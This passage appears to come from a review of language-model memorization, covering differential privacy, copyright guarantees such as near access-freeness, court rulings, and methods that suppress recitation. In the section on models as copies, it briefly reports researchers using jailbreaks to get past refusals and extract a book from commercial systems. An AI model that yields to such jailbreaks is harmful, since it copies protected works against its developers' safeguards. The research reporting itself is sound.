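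McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured these effects so that developers could predict a model's loss before training it. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in masked words, using 18 levels of noise. They could predict the loss from the size of the model, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the amount of noise in the averaged gradient.

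For a given amount of compute, the best model trained with differential privacy is much smaller than the best model trained without it. At 10²² arithmetic operations, it has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion in ordinary training. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter. For private training with ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter. VaultGemma's training processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, in about four passes over the data.

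More compute alone does not close the gap between private and ordinary training. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss stopped improving noticeably at about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. More compute allows larger batches, but a larger batch includes each person's data more often, which uses more of the privacy budget. Compute, data and ε therefore have to grow together. For a billion-parameter model, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. They cite an estimate that ordinary training could train a 20-billion-parameter model on about two billion examples.

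Raising ε to 1,000 removes any meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but the best number of tokens per parameter at that setting was still closer to the number at ε = 1 than to the number for ordinary training.

These results come from small models, and the effect of large batches was calculated, not measured. Still, a revised version of the method predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%, so the laws seem reliable at least up to that size. VaultGemma performs roughly as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier, and Sinha and McKenna expect better algorithms to narrow the gap.

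There may be a limit to what better algorithms can do. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, studied one pass through shuffled data in M steps. They proved that the noise level σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or a worst-case attacker keeps a substantial advantage, measured as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. For 100,000 steps, σ must be at least 0.21, or that advantage is at least 0.46. The threshold falls so slowly as M grows that extra steps hardly help, and in their experiments this much noise clearly reduced accuracy. They trace the limit to the standard assumption that the attacker sees every noisy update during training. A real attacker usually sees only the final model, so a guarantee designed for that case might require less noise.

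### Where the guarantee draws the line

DP has an advantage over the other definitions as a boundary between memorizing and generalizing because it needs no prompt, set of controls or description of the source, and it holds whatever the data contain. However, its limit on memorizing a text depends on how many units contain the text, not on what the text is. The table applies VaultGemma's guarantee to the earlier hard cases and two new ones. The verdicts follow from the definition, assuming the guarantee covers each sequence separately.

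| Text | Units that contain it | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers from 1 to 1,000 | many | nothing |
| The first 1,000 digits of pi | many | nothing |
| A national anthem | many | nothing |
| "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by" | many | nothing |
| Ada Lovelace's date of birth | many | nothing |
| A seven-digit phone number on one page | one | the chance of output is at most 7.4 in 10 million |
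| The same phone number on nine pages | nine | nothing |
| The year an obscure novel came out, on one page | one | the chance is at most about 7%, if a guess has a 1% chance |

DP gives the verdict that most people would want for the phone number on one page, but it treats the year of the novel in the same way. One is private and the other is the kind of fact that a reader might reasonably ask about. On the other side of the line are the anthem and the bestselling novel, which a model may recite in full without breaking the guarantee. (Near access-freeness, a guarantee designed for copyright, avoids this by comparing the model with one that never saw the work at all.)

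Someone also has to choose ε, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one value over another. *Stolen Memories* (2019) reports that Apple used an effective ε as high as 16 in some of its routines in 2017. The US Census Bureau used about 19.61 for the 2020 census, according to *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026). These are not language models, and their units differ from VaultGemma's, but they show how widely ε can vary among systems described as differentially private. At ε = 16, a model could have up to an 89% chance of printing a seven-digit phone number that appeared in only one unit of its training data, and at 19.61 the guarantee would not limit that chance at all.

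The unit that differential privacy protects, such as an email or a sender, matters as much as ε. Chua and colleagues studied the Enron emails, where the median sender wrote two of the training messages, the average sender 13 and the most prolific 5,049. With ε = 2 for each email, the median sender would have a meaningful guarantee for a 40-bit secret repeated in all their messages, but the average sender would have none.

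### Protecting a person instead of a passage

The natural remedy is user-level DP, which protects everything one person contributed as a single unit. Brown, Lee and colleagues point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that the definition was originally meant to work this way. One way to achieve it is to cap the number of records per person and add enough noise to protect a group of that size. Another is to average each person's gradients before clipping, so that a prolific writer has no more influence than anyone else.

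Chua and colleagues measured how much performance drops when whole users or books are protected. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model with at most ten records per user or book and scored it by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the Enron emails, with the sender as the protected unit, perplexity was 19.53 without privacy, 28.51 at ε = 8 and 35.23 at ε = 1. On a collection of book summaries, with the book as the unit, it was 25.62, 27.00 and 27.31. The drop in performance therefore varies a lot with the data, though the emails are probably closer to what a company would want to train on.

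User-level DP only works if the developer knows who wrote what, and scraped web pages rarely include that information. Sinha and McKenna say that user-level DP would be a better choice than sequence-level DP wherever data map clearly to users.

Even with perfect records of authorship, a privacy guarantee for each person's own writing can fail to protect their secrets, because other people often write them down. Brown, Lee and colleagues found an Enron employee who had emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague. She had written nothing in the collection, so removing all of her text would have left the number in place. They also describe Alice, who texts a friend about her divorce. When the friend texts someone else about it, the secret is in his messages too, and a guarantee for Alice's messages doesn't cover them.

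Some secrets are shared by hundreds of people. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing. If each had mentioned the investigation in emails, differential privacy's protection for a group of 300 would have been meaningless at any ε that developers use. Repetition is a poor sign that information is harmless. Brown, Lee and colleagues argue that no number of people is large enough to make a secret public.

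"What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?" describes an ideal guarantee that would cover each secret, so that removing every mention of Alice's divorce would have little effect on training. But a developer would first have to find all the mentions, including indirect ones such as a question about custody of the children. One of DP's main attractions was that it avoided such judgements. The paper concludes that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly meant for the public.

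A defender of DP can accept all of this. DP guarantees that a person's decision to contribute data will make little difference to them, even when other people reveal that person's secrets. Brown, Lee and colleagues agree that this formal guarantee still holds, and that training a model with DP is better for privacy than training it without. They object to calling the result "privacy-preserving", because most people understand this to mean that the model won't reveal their secrets.

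### Public pretraining and private fine-tuning

Most work on DP avoids the loss of accuracy by training the model on public web data without privacy and applying DP only when fine-tuning on sensitive data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) report in *Position* that the best DP model trained only on ImageNet labelled 39.39% of new images correctly at ε = 8, while a model first trained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

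Tramèr and colleagues object that the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with ε = 0.1. Peter W., their name for the man whose contact details GPT-2 printed, types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully say that its fine-tuning met the guarantee, since the number came from a web page in the pretraining data, but few people in his position would be satisfied with that answer.

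Public data can also contain things that nobody meant to publish. GPT-2's training data included the transcript of a private online conversation whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded it. In another case, a programmer reportedly uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet by mistake, and a coding assistant trained on the upload revealed it to someone who emptied the wallet. Tramèr and colleagues argue against blaming only whoever published the data, because a model makes such information much easier to find.

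Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the gains in accuracy measure private learning. Every category in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has little left to learn from the "private" images. CLIP, trained on 400 million web images, labels 96.2% of CIFAR-10's images correctly. Because it never trained on CIFAR-10, this counts as perfect privacy (ε = 0). Hospital records may look much less like web data. Later work that they discuss came close to non-private accuracy on medical images after public pretraining, but did not compare the result with a model trained privately from scratch.

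VaultGemma's developers cite this criticism as a reason for using DP from the start. Private fine-tuning still protects the fine-tuning data, which may be enough for a company concerned only about its customers' messages, but it doesn't limit what the finished model as a whole has memorized.

### Protection in practice at large ε

The strongest argument for using DP even with a large ε is that attacks often fail at values of ε too large for the guarantee to rule them out. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) gives a theoretical reason, proving that even very weak DP protects an example from reconstruction if the attacker knows little about it beforehand. The same reasoning applies to the 40-bit secret, because an attacker who starts with almost no chance of guessing it must learn a great deal from the model to recover it. McKenna and colleagues note that earlier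 studies found protection against reconstruction even at ε above 1,000.

A large ε protects less against membership inference than against reconstruction, because detecting that an example was in the training data takes only one bit. In tests on synthetic tables, *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* found that reconstruction stopped improving at a fairly small ε, while membership inference kept improving up to ε = 1,000 for two of the methods. A developer who cares only about verbatim copying could therefore reasonably accept a much larger ε than a hospital whose patients don't want anyone to know they were treated there.

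The protection a large ε gives also depends on the algorithm. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) found that two algorithms with the same ε can differ in how well they resist reconstruction, so a developer can't judge a model's safety from ε alone. *Stolen Memories* tested its own membership attack on models trained with DP and concluded that the benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

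Many of the reassuring tests also assume that training examples are independent of one another. Humphries and colleagues instead used training data that differed systematically from the data outside it, such as records all from one hospital or region. Membership attacks became much more accurate, and when a clustering algorithm separated the two groups, an attack could identify the training examples perfectly despite DP. The guarantee still holds, because an attacker can learn that the model trained on a certain hospital's records without any one record having much influence on the model. But that knowledge may still reveal that a particular patient's record was used.

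At ε = 1,000, the mathematical guarantee is too weak to rule out a successful attack. Anyone relying on protection at that level is therefore relying on the failure of known attacks, just as with a model trained without DP that passes the prefix test. The noise may well make those attacks fail more often, but a better attack could still succeed.

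## Limits on copying made for copyright

Differential privacy limits the copying of a fact that appears on one page, but not of a bestseller repeated on thousands of pages. Under copyright law, anyone may repeat the fact, but nobody may reprint the bestseller without permission, however many websites already have. Researchers have therefore proposed guarantees designed for copyright, and courts have begun to rule on models that memorized protected works.

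### What copyright protects

Most of this research follows US law, which requires someone who sues for copying to prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to it. Similarity without access is lawful. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes the Supreme Court's example of two poets who know nothing of each other and write identical poems, both of which count as original.

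Copyright protects a work's original expression but not its ideas, facts or methods. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. One court let a film studio reuse the outline of the play *Abie's Irish Rose*, in which a Jewish and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, and the families make peace after grandchildren arrive. Another let CBS draw heavily on Jay Robert Nash's books about the gangster John Dillinger, because Nash's theories and evidence were not protected.

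The law sometimes lets people copy expression too. They may copy insignificant amounts, and they may copy more if the use is fair. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. The Supreme Court accepted that a rap group's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use, even though the group copied much of the song.

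Elkin-Koren and colleagues conclude that guarantees like differential privacy are both too strict and too lenient for copyright. They are too strict because they limit the influence of ideas, facts, parodies and works whose copyright has expired, and too lenient because protected expression can reach a model through other works. For example, Andy Warhol made portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on those portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright even if her photograph was not in the training data. Attribution decay has the same weakness, since an image can copy a famous picture without depending on any one training file.

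Vyas and colleagues also note that a few bits can reveal a medical diagnosis, whatever the wording, but are unlikely to infringe copyright, which does not cover names, titles or slogans. They therefore wanted a definition that restricts a model's outputs, regardless of what it stores.

### Near access-freeness

The definition compares a model with others that never saw the work in question. For each copyrighted work C in the training data, the developer names a "safe" model, safe_C, that had no access to C. One way to get it is to retrain without C. A model p is k-near access-free, or k-NAF, if for every work C, prompt x and output y,

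p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

Adding up this inequality over all the outputs that are substantially similar to C gives

chance that p copies C ≤ 2ᵏ × chance that safe_C copies C

The safe model can copy C only by chance, so the right-hand side is usually tiny. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gives unseen 50-token passages of prose probabilities of roughly 10⁻²¹ or less. If a safe model does the same and k is 10 bits, the real model's probability of generating such a passage is at most about 10⁻¹⁸.

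If the prompt contains the whole work and asks for a copy, the safe model will also copy it, so the bound allows the real model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable, since people don't blame a word processor for text that a user pastes into it.

The factor 2ᵏ plays the same role as e^ε in differential privacy, and k = 2.9 corresponds to ε = 2. But differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the model by any means, whereas NAF limits only its outputs. A model could hold its entire training set in its parameters and still satisfy NAF. The developer also chooses the safe models. If the developer can find every copy of a novel, removing them all from the safe models' training data avoids the problem of repeated text.

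NAF is also one-sided, since it lets an output be much less likely than it is under the safe model. Elkin-Koren and colleagues consider this better suited to copyright, but they point out that, oddly, a program that ignores its training data and always prints the same original poem violates NAF unless the safe models are also likely to print that poem.

### Building a compliant model from two halves

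Retraining without each work in turn would take as many models as there are works. Vyas and colleagues found a construction that needs only two:

1. Split the training data into two halves so that no work appears in both.
2. Train one model on each half, giving q₁ and q₂.
3. For each possible output, take the smaller of the two probabilities.
4. Divide by Z, the sum of all these smaller probabilities, so that the results add up to 1.

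For any work, at least one of the two models was not trained on it and can serve as the safe model. The combined model's probability for an output is at most 1/Z times its probability under either q₁ or q₂, so the combined model satisfies NAF with k = log₂(1/Z). Z measures how much the two models overlap, from 0 if they have no possible output in common to 1 if they behave identically.

Suppose that, for some prompt, q₁ has memorized a passage and outputs it with probability 0.90, while q₂ was not trained on it and outputs it with probability 0.001. Suppose also that the two models assign the same relative probabilities to all other outputs. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each output gives 0.001 for the passage and a total of 0.10 for everything else, so Z = 0.101. The combined model outputs the passage with probability 0.001 / 0.101, or about 0.0099. This is about ten times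 the probability under q₂ and a ninetieth of the probability under q₁, and k is 3.3 bits. For a longer passage, which q₂ might output with probability 10⁻²¹, the combined model's probability would be about 10⁻²⁰.

Each model learns from only half of the data, which lowers its quality somewhat. If a work appears in m training items, the developer must split the data into m + 1 parts to guarantee that at least one part lacks it. For a novel repeated on thousands of websites, this would require thousands of models, each trained on a tiny fraction of the data. The alternative is to find all the copies and put them in the same part. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping works by content or author and expect the result to be approximate.

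Nobody can add up probabilities over every possible image or text, so they also propose a filter. It draws an output from an ordinary model trained on all the data and rejects the output if that model gives it more than 2ᵏ times the probability that at least one of the half-data models does. To test the filter, they added many copies of two other images, which stood in for copyrighted works, to CIFAR-10. The ordinary model reproduced both images. With the filter, none of 2,000 generated images copied either one, and the filter rejected only 3.5% of outputs.

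The threshold in this test was 500 bits. A typical CIFAR-10 image takes about 7,680 bits to encode, so even with a threshold this high, the guarantee would keep the chance of an exact copy below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. This estimate does not cover near-copies.

In a proof of concept for text, Vyas and colleagues trained two models of 350 million parameters on separate parts of a web collection and combined them one token at a time. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either one alone. But k then applies to each token, so the total allowed for a passage grows with its length. Suppose q₁ would output a 50-token passage with probability 0.90 and q₂ with probability 10⁻²¹, and that each spreads its uncertainty evenly over the tokens. Then q₁ gives each correct token a probability of 0.998 and q₂ gives it 0.38. After taking the smaller probabilities and rescaling, the combined model gives each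 correct token about 0.994 and the whole passage about 76%, whereas combining whole passages would have given 10⁻²⁰. Uncertainty in real text is less evenly spread, and a few tokens with very low probability under q₂ could break the copy. Still, combining token by token, which is easy to run, protects far less than combining whole passages as in the theorem.

### How a compliant model can still copy

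The two-model construction works in the example because q₁ leaves some probability for other outputs. In the table, q₂ stays at 0.001 while q₁ becomes more certain.

| Probability of the passage under q₁ | Probability under the combined model | k in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99% | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 9.1% | 6.5 |
| 0.999 | 50% | 9.0 |
| 1 | 100% | 10.0 |

When q₁ gives the passage probability 1, the passage is the only output that both models can produce, so rescaling raises its probability to 1. The theorem still holds, but k is so large for this prompt that the bound does not rule out copying.

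Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, uses this weakness to prove that the construction can fail completely. A developer can modify any training method to build an index that lists each training work under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the work. Applying the two-model construction to this method produces a combined model that returns the work with certainty, provided that no other work in the data has the same description. In Cohen's example, a prompt asking for rhyming advice about getting on in life and coping with fear, loneliness and confusion could return Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* word for word, although the user has done nothing wrong because the prompt contains only ideas.

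Even if a developer fixes one k for every prompt, the leaks add up over many prompts. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with ten random bits. Setting k = 10 allows the real model to answer the first question with the first ten bits of a book, the second with the next ten, and so on. Each answer is exactly 2¹⁰ times as probable as under the safe model, and 100 questions recover 1,000 bits. A small k only slows this down. Setting k = 0.1 allows the model to give the correct value of a bit 53.6% of the time instead of 50%, and a user who asks 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. Cohen proves that for any k above zero, some k-NAF model lets a user rebuild the entire training set.

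These models are contrived to make the point, and Cohen accepts that NAF may offer useful protection in many natural settings. There is also some evidence that similar protection can fail in ordinary models. Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators with a filter similar to that of Vyas and colleagues. Prompting with a work's original caption produced a copy 0.40% of the time, and repeating the prompt and keeping the closest match raised this to 13.64%. With prompts optimized to produce a copy, the rates were 8.52% and 77.36%. The attackers knew which work they wanted, and the theorem doesn't directly cover the filter, which kept a fixed share of the least suspicious outputs instead of applying a fixed threshold. Cohen still regards the results as strong evidence of a weakness.

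NAF also has a legal problem. Its rationale is that the output is close to what a model without access to the work would have produced. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that a copier can't defend itself by saying it would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, since the defendant did have access to the work through the model. On this view, NAF helps only by making outputs similar to the work rare.

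A developer might try to make NAF less strict by letting the safe models learn what the law permits. The safe model for a novel could then be trained on the novel and produce parodies of it. But the definition applies to every work at once. The safe model for another novel, which wasn't trained on this one, would almost never produce the parody, so the NAF model has to suppress it. Elkin-Koren and colleagues conclude that all the safe models would have to treat a work in much the same way, which defeats the purpose of having a separate one for each work.

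### Blameless users in a clean room

Cohen's alternative guarantee protects the person using the model. It borrows from a practice in reverse engineering, where a company tells a team what a product does but never shows them the product. If the team's version resembles the original, the resemblance is not the result of copying.

The definition starts with a model trained on data that excludes a copyrighted work c and every item derived from it. A user of this model can enter any number of prompts and draw on any outside knowledge. The user is β-blameless if, for every c, the final result has a probability of at most β of being substantially similar to c or to any protected work that the training data did not draw on. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work when using the real model, which is trained on all the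 data.

The definition protects users who type in only ideas, but not someone who types in a poem and asks for a copy, because that person would have copied it in the clean room too. Cohen proves that if the same ideas can take many dissimilar forms, no method that lets users retrieve training works from the works' ideas can be clean.

Differential privacy provides this protection if the data are "golden", meaning that at most one training item derives from any copyrighted work. For an (ε, δ)-DP method and data that draw on N protected works, Cohen proves cleanness with

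κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Removing one work changes golden data by at most one item, so a blameless user's chance of copying that work is at most e^ε × β + δ. Adding these limits over all N works gives every term of the formula except one β, which covers protected works outside the data. The number of prompts doesn't matter, because the differential privacy guarantee holds for any use of the finished model.

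Cohen takes ε = 5 and N = 200,000 and compares an amateur writing a wedding toast, who can accept a 10% risk, with Stephen King writing a bestseller, who can accept a risk of one in a billion. If δ is negligible, the formula implies that β must be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for the toast and 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the novel. Cohen's paper gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which do not follow from the formula. Cohen guesses that a careful user could reach a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, so the toast is borderline and King would have to write without the model. The factor N is pessimistic, though, because most works are so unlike the toast that the risk of copying them is practically zero.

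Golden data are hard to make, because two items that share no wording may still derive from the same protected work. Cohen thinks it is feasible to collect tens of thousands of items, which might be enough for fine-tuning, but hopeless to collect enough for pretraining. VaultGemma would not qualify, because its guarantee protects each sequence separately and a 100,000-word novel fills about 130 sequences.

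A bigger gap is that nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid being unduly influenced by works they know, except that they seem to manage it every day. Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule, under which the developer pays for copying if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for both sides can check this.

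### Whether the model itself is a copy

NAF and the clean-room definition concern a model's outputs. If the model's parameters count as a copy of a book, a developer might infringe copyright by distributing the model, even if no user sees a line of the book.

A. Feder Cooper, the first author of the 200-book study, and the law professor James Grimmelmann argued in 2025 that a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. According to Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026), the US Copyright Office cited them for the point that learned patterns range from very abstract to very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is itself the memorized training data.

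Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict a narrower rule. They expect courts to find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work. They think that this is the most likely result under current US law but an unsatisfying one, and they suggest changing the law. (Lemley formerly represented the defendants in three of the American cases.)

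Much depends on what "straightforward" means. Rijo reports that Stanford researchers extracted long stretches of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from four commercial systems in January 2026, using jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) to get past some systems' refusals.

| System | Share of the book recovered | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 jailbreak attempts, $55 to $135 per book |
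| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no jailbreak, $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | about 4% | 5,179 attempts |

Extracting the book was straightforward from Gemini by almost any standard, but not from GPT-4.1. Claude is harder to classify because most of the book could be extracted, but only by someone determined to break its rules. A rule based on extraction could also make a model's legal status depend on its safeguards. If a developer trained the model to refuse such requests, the same memorized book might no longer count as a copy.

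European courts disagree on whether a model can itself be a copy of works it was trained on. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, and held that OpenAI's ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, which had appeared in its outputs. The same year, the High Court in London found that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was not itself an infringing copy of photographs belonging to the picture agency Getty Images.

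The Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. Suno lost on most points, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*. According to The Freelance's *German court found ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found that Suno had infringed copyright by training on the songs, holding memorized copies in the model and offering the model to the public, and through the model's outputs. The court reasoned that the model copies the songs because people can get the originals back out, and it compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards some of the sound.

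The comparison with MP3 files works for songs that a user can recover from a model, but MP3 encoding preserves a version of every song, while a model retains only some of its training data. Lemley and Cooper's test might reconcile the German and English rulings if lyrics are easy to extract from ChatGPT and Getty's photographs are hard to extract from Stable Diffusion.

| Dispute | Is the model a copy? | Latest status |
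|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich | yes, of the lyrics it memorized | trial-court ruling, November 2025 |
| Getty v Stability AI, London | no | Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 |
| GEMA v Suno, Munich | yes, of the songs it memorized | trial-court ruling, July 2026 |
| US lawsuits | no ruling yet | more than 100 cases pending |

The Court of Appeal may not settle the matter for Britain, judging by the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing responses from its Gemini chatbot, though the adviser's opinion does not bind the court.

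### Memorized output in US courts

American judges have rejected the broadest copyright claims about models. Lemley and Cooper cite Andersen v. Stability AI and Kadrey v. Meta, in which judges dismissed claims that the model itself was an infringing derivative of its training data. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a judge dismissed a claim that every output of a model infringed the copyright in its training books. Judges have let narrower claims go ahead, including those by *The New York Times* and others that particular outputs were substantially similar to their works.

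Memorized text is therefore central evidence in the case against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which both sides asked for judgment without a trial in September 2026. Rijo reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim copies, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, with the longest passages at 29 and 43 words. They also sent more than 250 million prompts designed to force copying, mostly to versions that the public doesn't use in ChatGPT. These prompts produced partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works, averaging less than 4.4% of each work.

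Both sets of figures can be right, because they measure different things. The rate in ordinary conversations estimates how often readers get a copy, which bears on the harm to the publishers' market. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies. The forced extraction estimates what the models hold, which would matter if a court treated a model as a copy. Neither average is enough to decide a particular author's claim.

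Most US lawsuits are about the copies that developers make to train their models. In 2025, judges in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta found this copying to be fair use, though the Kadrey judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Another judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld that ruling in September 2026. Cooke's *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers* (2026) reports that the fair-use question in the OpenAI case was still open in November, when the music industry filed a brief. Even a perfect guarantee about a model's outputs would not decide these disputes, because the developer makes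 the copies before the model produces anything.

### What a bound can decide

The table compares the guarantees with copyright law on six kinds of text. The DP column assumes VaultGemma's guarantee. The NAF column assumes a small k, a list of protected works that includes any page or story the text comes from, and safe models trained without any copy of those works. The last column gives the usual position under US law, though a court could rule differently on particular facts.

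| Output | DP | NAF | US copyright law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone number that appears on one page | limit | limit | free to repeat |
| The year an obscure novel came out, from one page | limit | limit | free to repeat |
| The plot of an obscure one-page story, in new words | limit | limit | usually free |
| A national anthem whose copyright has expired | no limit | no limit | free to repeat |
| A parody that borrows lines from a bestseller | no limit | limit | often fair use |
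| A chapter of a bestseller that thousands of sites repeat | no limit | limit | needs permission |

NAF gives the right answer for the copied chapter, where differential privacy fails, but it also restricts facts, plots and parodies. The two-model construction uses only the models' probabilities, so it suppresses a fact that only one model gives reliably in the same way that it suppresses a copied passage. If q₁ gives the novel's year with probability 0.90 and q₂ guesses it with probability 0.01, the combined model gives the year only about 9% of the time.

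A bound can limit how much training on a work raises the chance that a model's output copies it. NAF does this for a single answer, and the clean-room definition does it for everything a user makes with the model. Once someone chooses an acceptable risk, the bound also determines how strong the training guarantee must be and how careful users must be.

People still have to choose an acceptable level of risk, list the protected works and decide which other texts derive from them. They also have to decide how similar is too similar, whether stored text that nobody can extract counts as a copy, and whether the developer or the user is liable for copying. A bound is even less able to settle fair use, which depends on what someone does with the text. A model could output the same verse with the same probability for a critic and for a songbook publisher, and only the critic might be entitled to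 use it.

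## What limiting memorization does to capability and safety

Limiting memorization for privacy or copyright also changes what a model can do. The long-tail theorem predicts that accuracy on rare cases will fall, but the theorem is about classifiers. A language model recites passages, recalls facts and works through problems, and a limit on memorization may not affect these abilities equally.

### Editing a finished model

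*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) edits the parameters of a trained language model, OLMo 2 7B, to stop it from reciting its training data. The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, the loss is sharply curved in some directions, because a small change along them destroys the exact recall. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat when averaged over a lot of text, while directions that many inputs use stay curved. The method therefore removes the flat directions and keeps the curved ones.

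To estimate curvature, they ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded the inputs to each parameter matrix they wanted to edit, along with the gradients at its output. They then broke each matrix into components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern. A component's curvature is approximately μ × λ, where μ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in the text and λ measures how strongly the loss responds to the output pattern. They kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They edited only three of the model's 32 layers.

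The test used passages that the original model could complete word for word, either 48 tokens after a 64-token prefix or the last eight tokens of a famous quotation. The table also includes Balanced Subnet, an earlier method that uses a list of memorized passages to learn which parameters to switch off.

| Measure | Original model | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
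| Quotations completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text (lower is better) | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |

Balanced Subnet did much worse on the quotations, which were unlike the passages on its list. The curvature edit needs no such list, although the researchers used memorized passages to decide which layers to edit. Both methods also degrade the model. Perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, so the edited model needs about 0.26 more bits to encode each token of ordinary text.

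Merullo and colleagues then measured how much of its original score the edited model kept on other tasks.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning without numbers | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

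In one school math problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, its score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science. On factual recall, its accuracy changed by only a few points for common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but dropped by 78% for the rarest, such as a company and its chief executive.

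Limiting memorization can remove most recitation while preserving reasoning and recall of well-known facts, but it also impairs arithmetic and recall of rare facts. The reason arithmetic gets worse is less clear. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums, or that exact calculation may depend on easily disrupted mechanisms that few inputs use. Their method can't distinguish these explanations, so low curvature doesn't prove that a model has memorized something.

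They also don't claim to have erased the passages, which may resurface after further training. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exact copying rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

The same edit raised the accuracy of an image classifier trained on data with 10% random labels from 67.0% to 71.7% on new images. Before the edit, the classifier repeated the random label for 81.6% of the randomly labelled images. Afterward, it did so for 3.5% and gave 66.5% their true label. The memorized labels were pure noise, whereas a language model's memorized text also contains facts that someone may ask about.

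### Preventing recitation during training

In 2024, Hans and colleagues proposed the goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens, for instance one in four, out of the training loss so that the model never learns to predict them from that passage. If 12 tokens of a 50-token suffix were left out of the loss and the model can guess each of them half the time, it will complete the suffix about once in 4,000 attempts. Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 models this way and found much less extractable text, with little or no effect on benchmark scores.

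The goldfish loss leaves out tokens based on the few tokens before them. A repeated passage therefore has the same tokens left out every time, while a fact repeated in different words has different ones left out, so the model can still learn it. But if a fact appears only once and its answer is a single token, there is a one-in-four chance that the model never trains on the answer. These gaps would hardly show in average benchmark scores.

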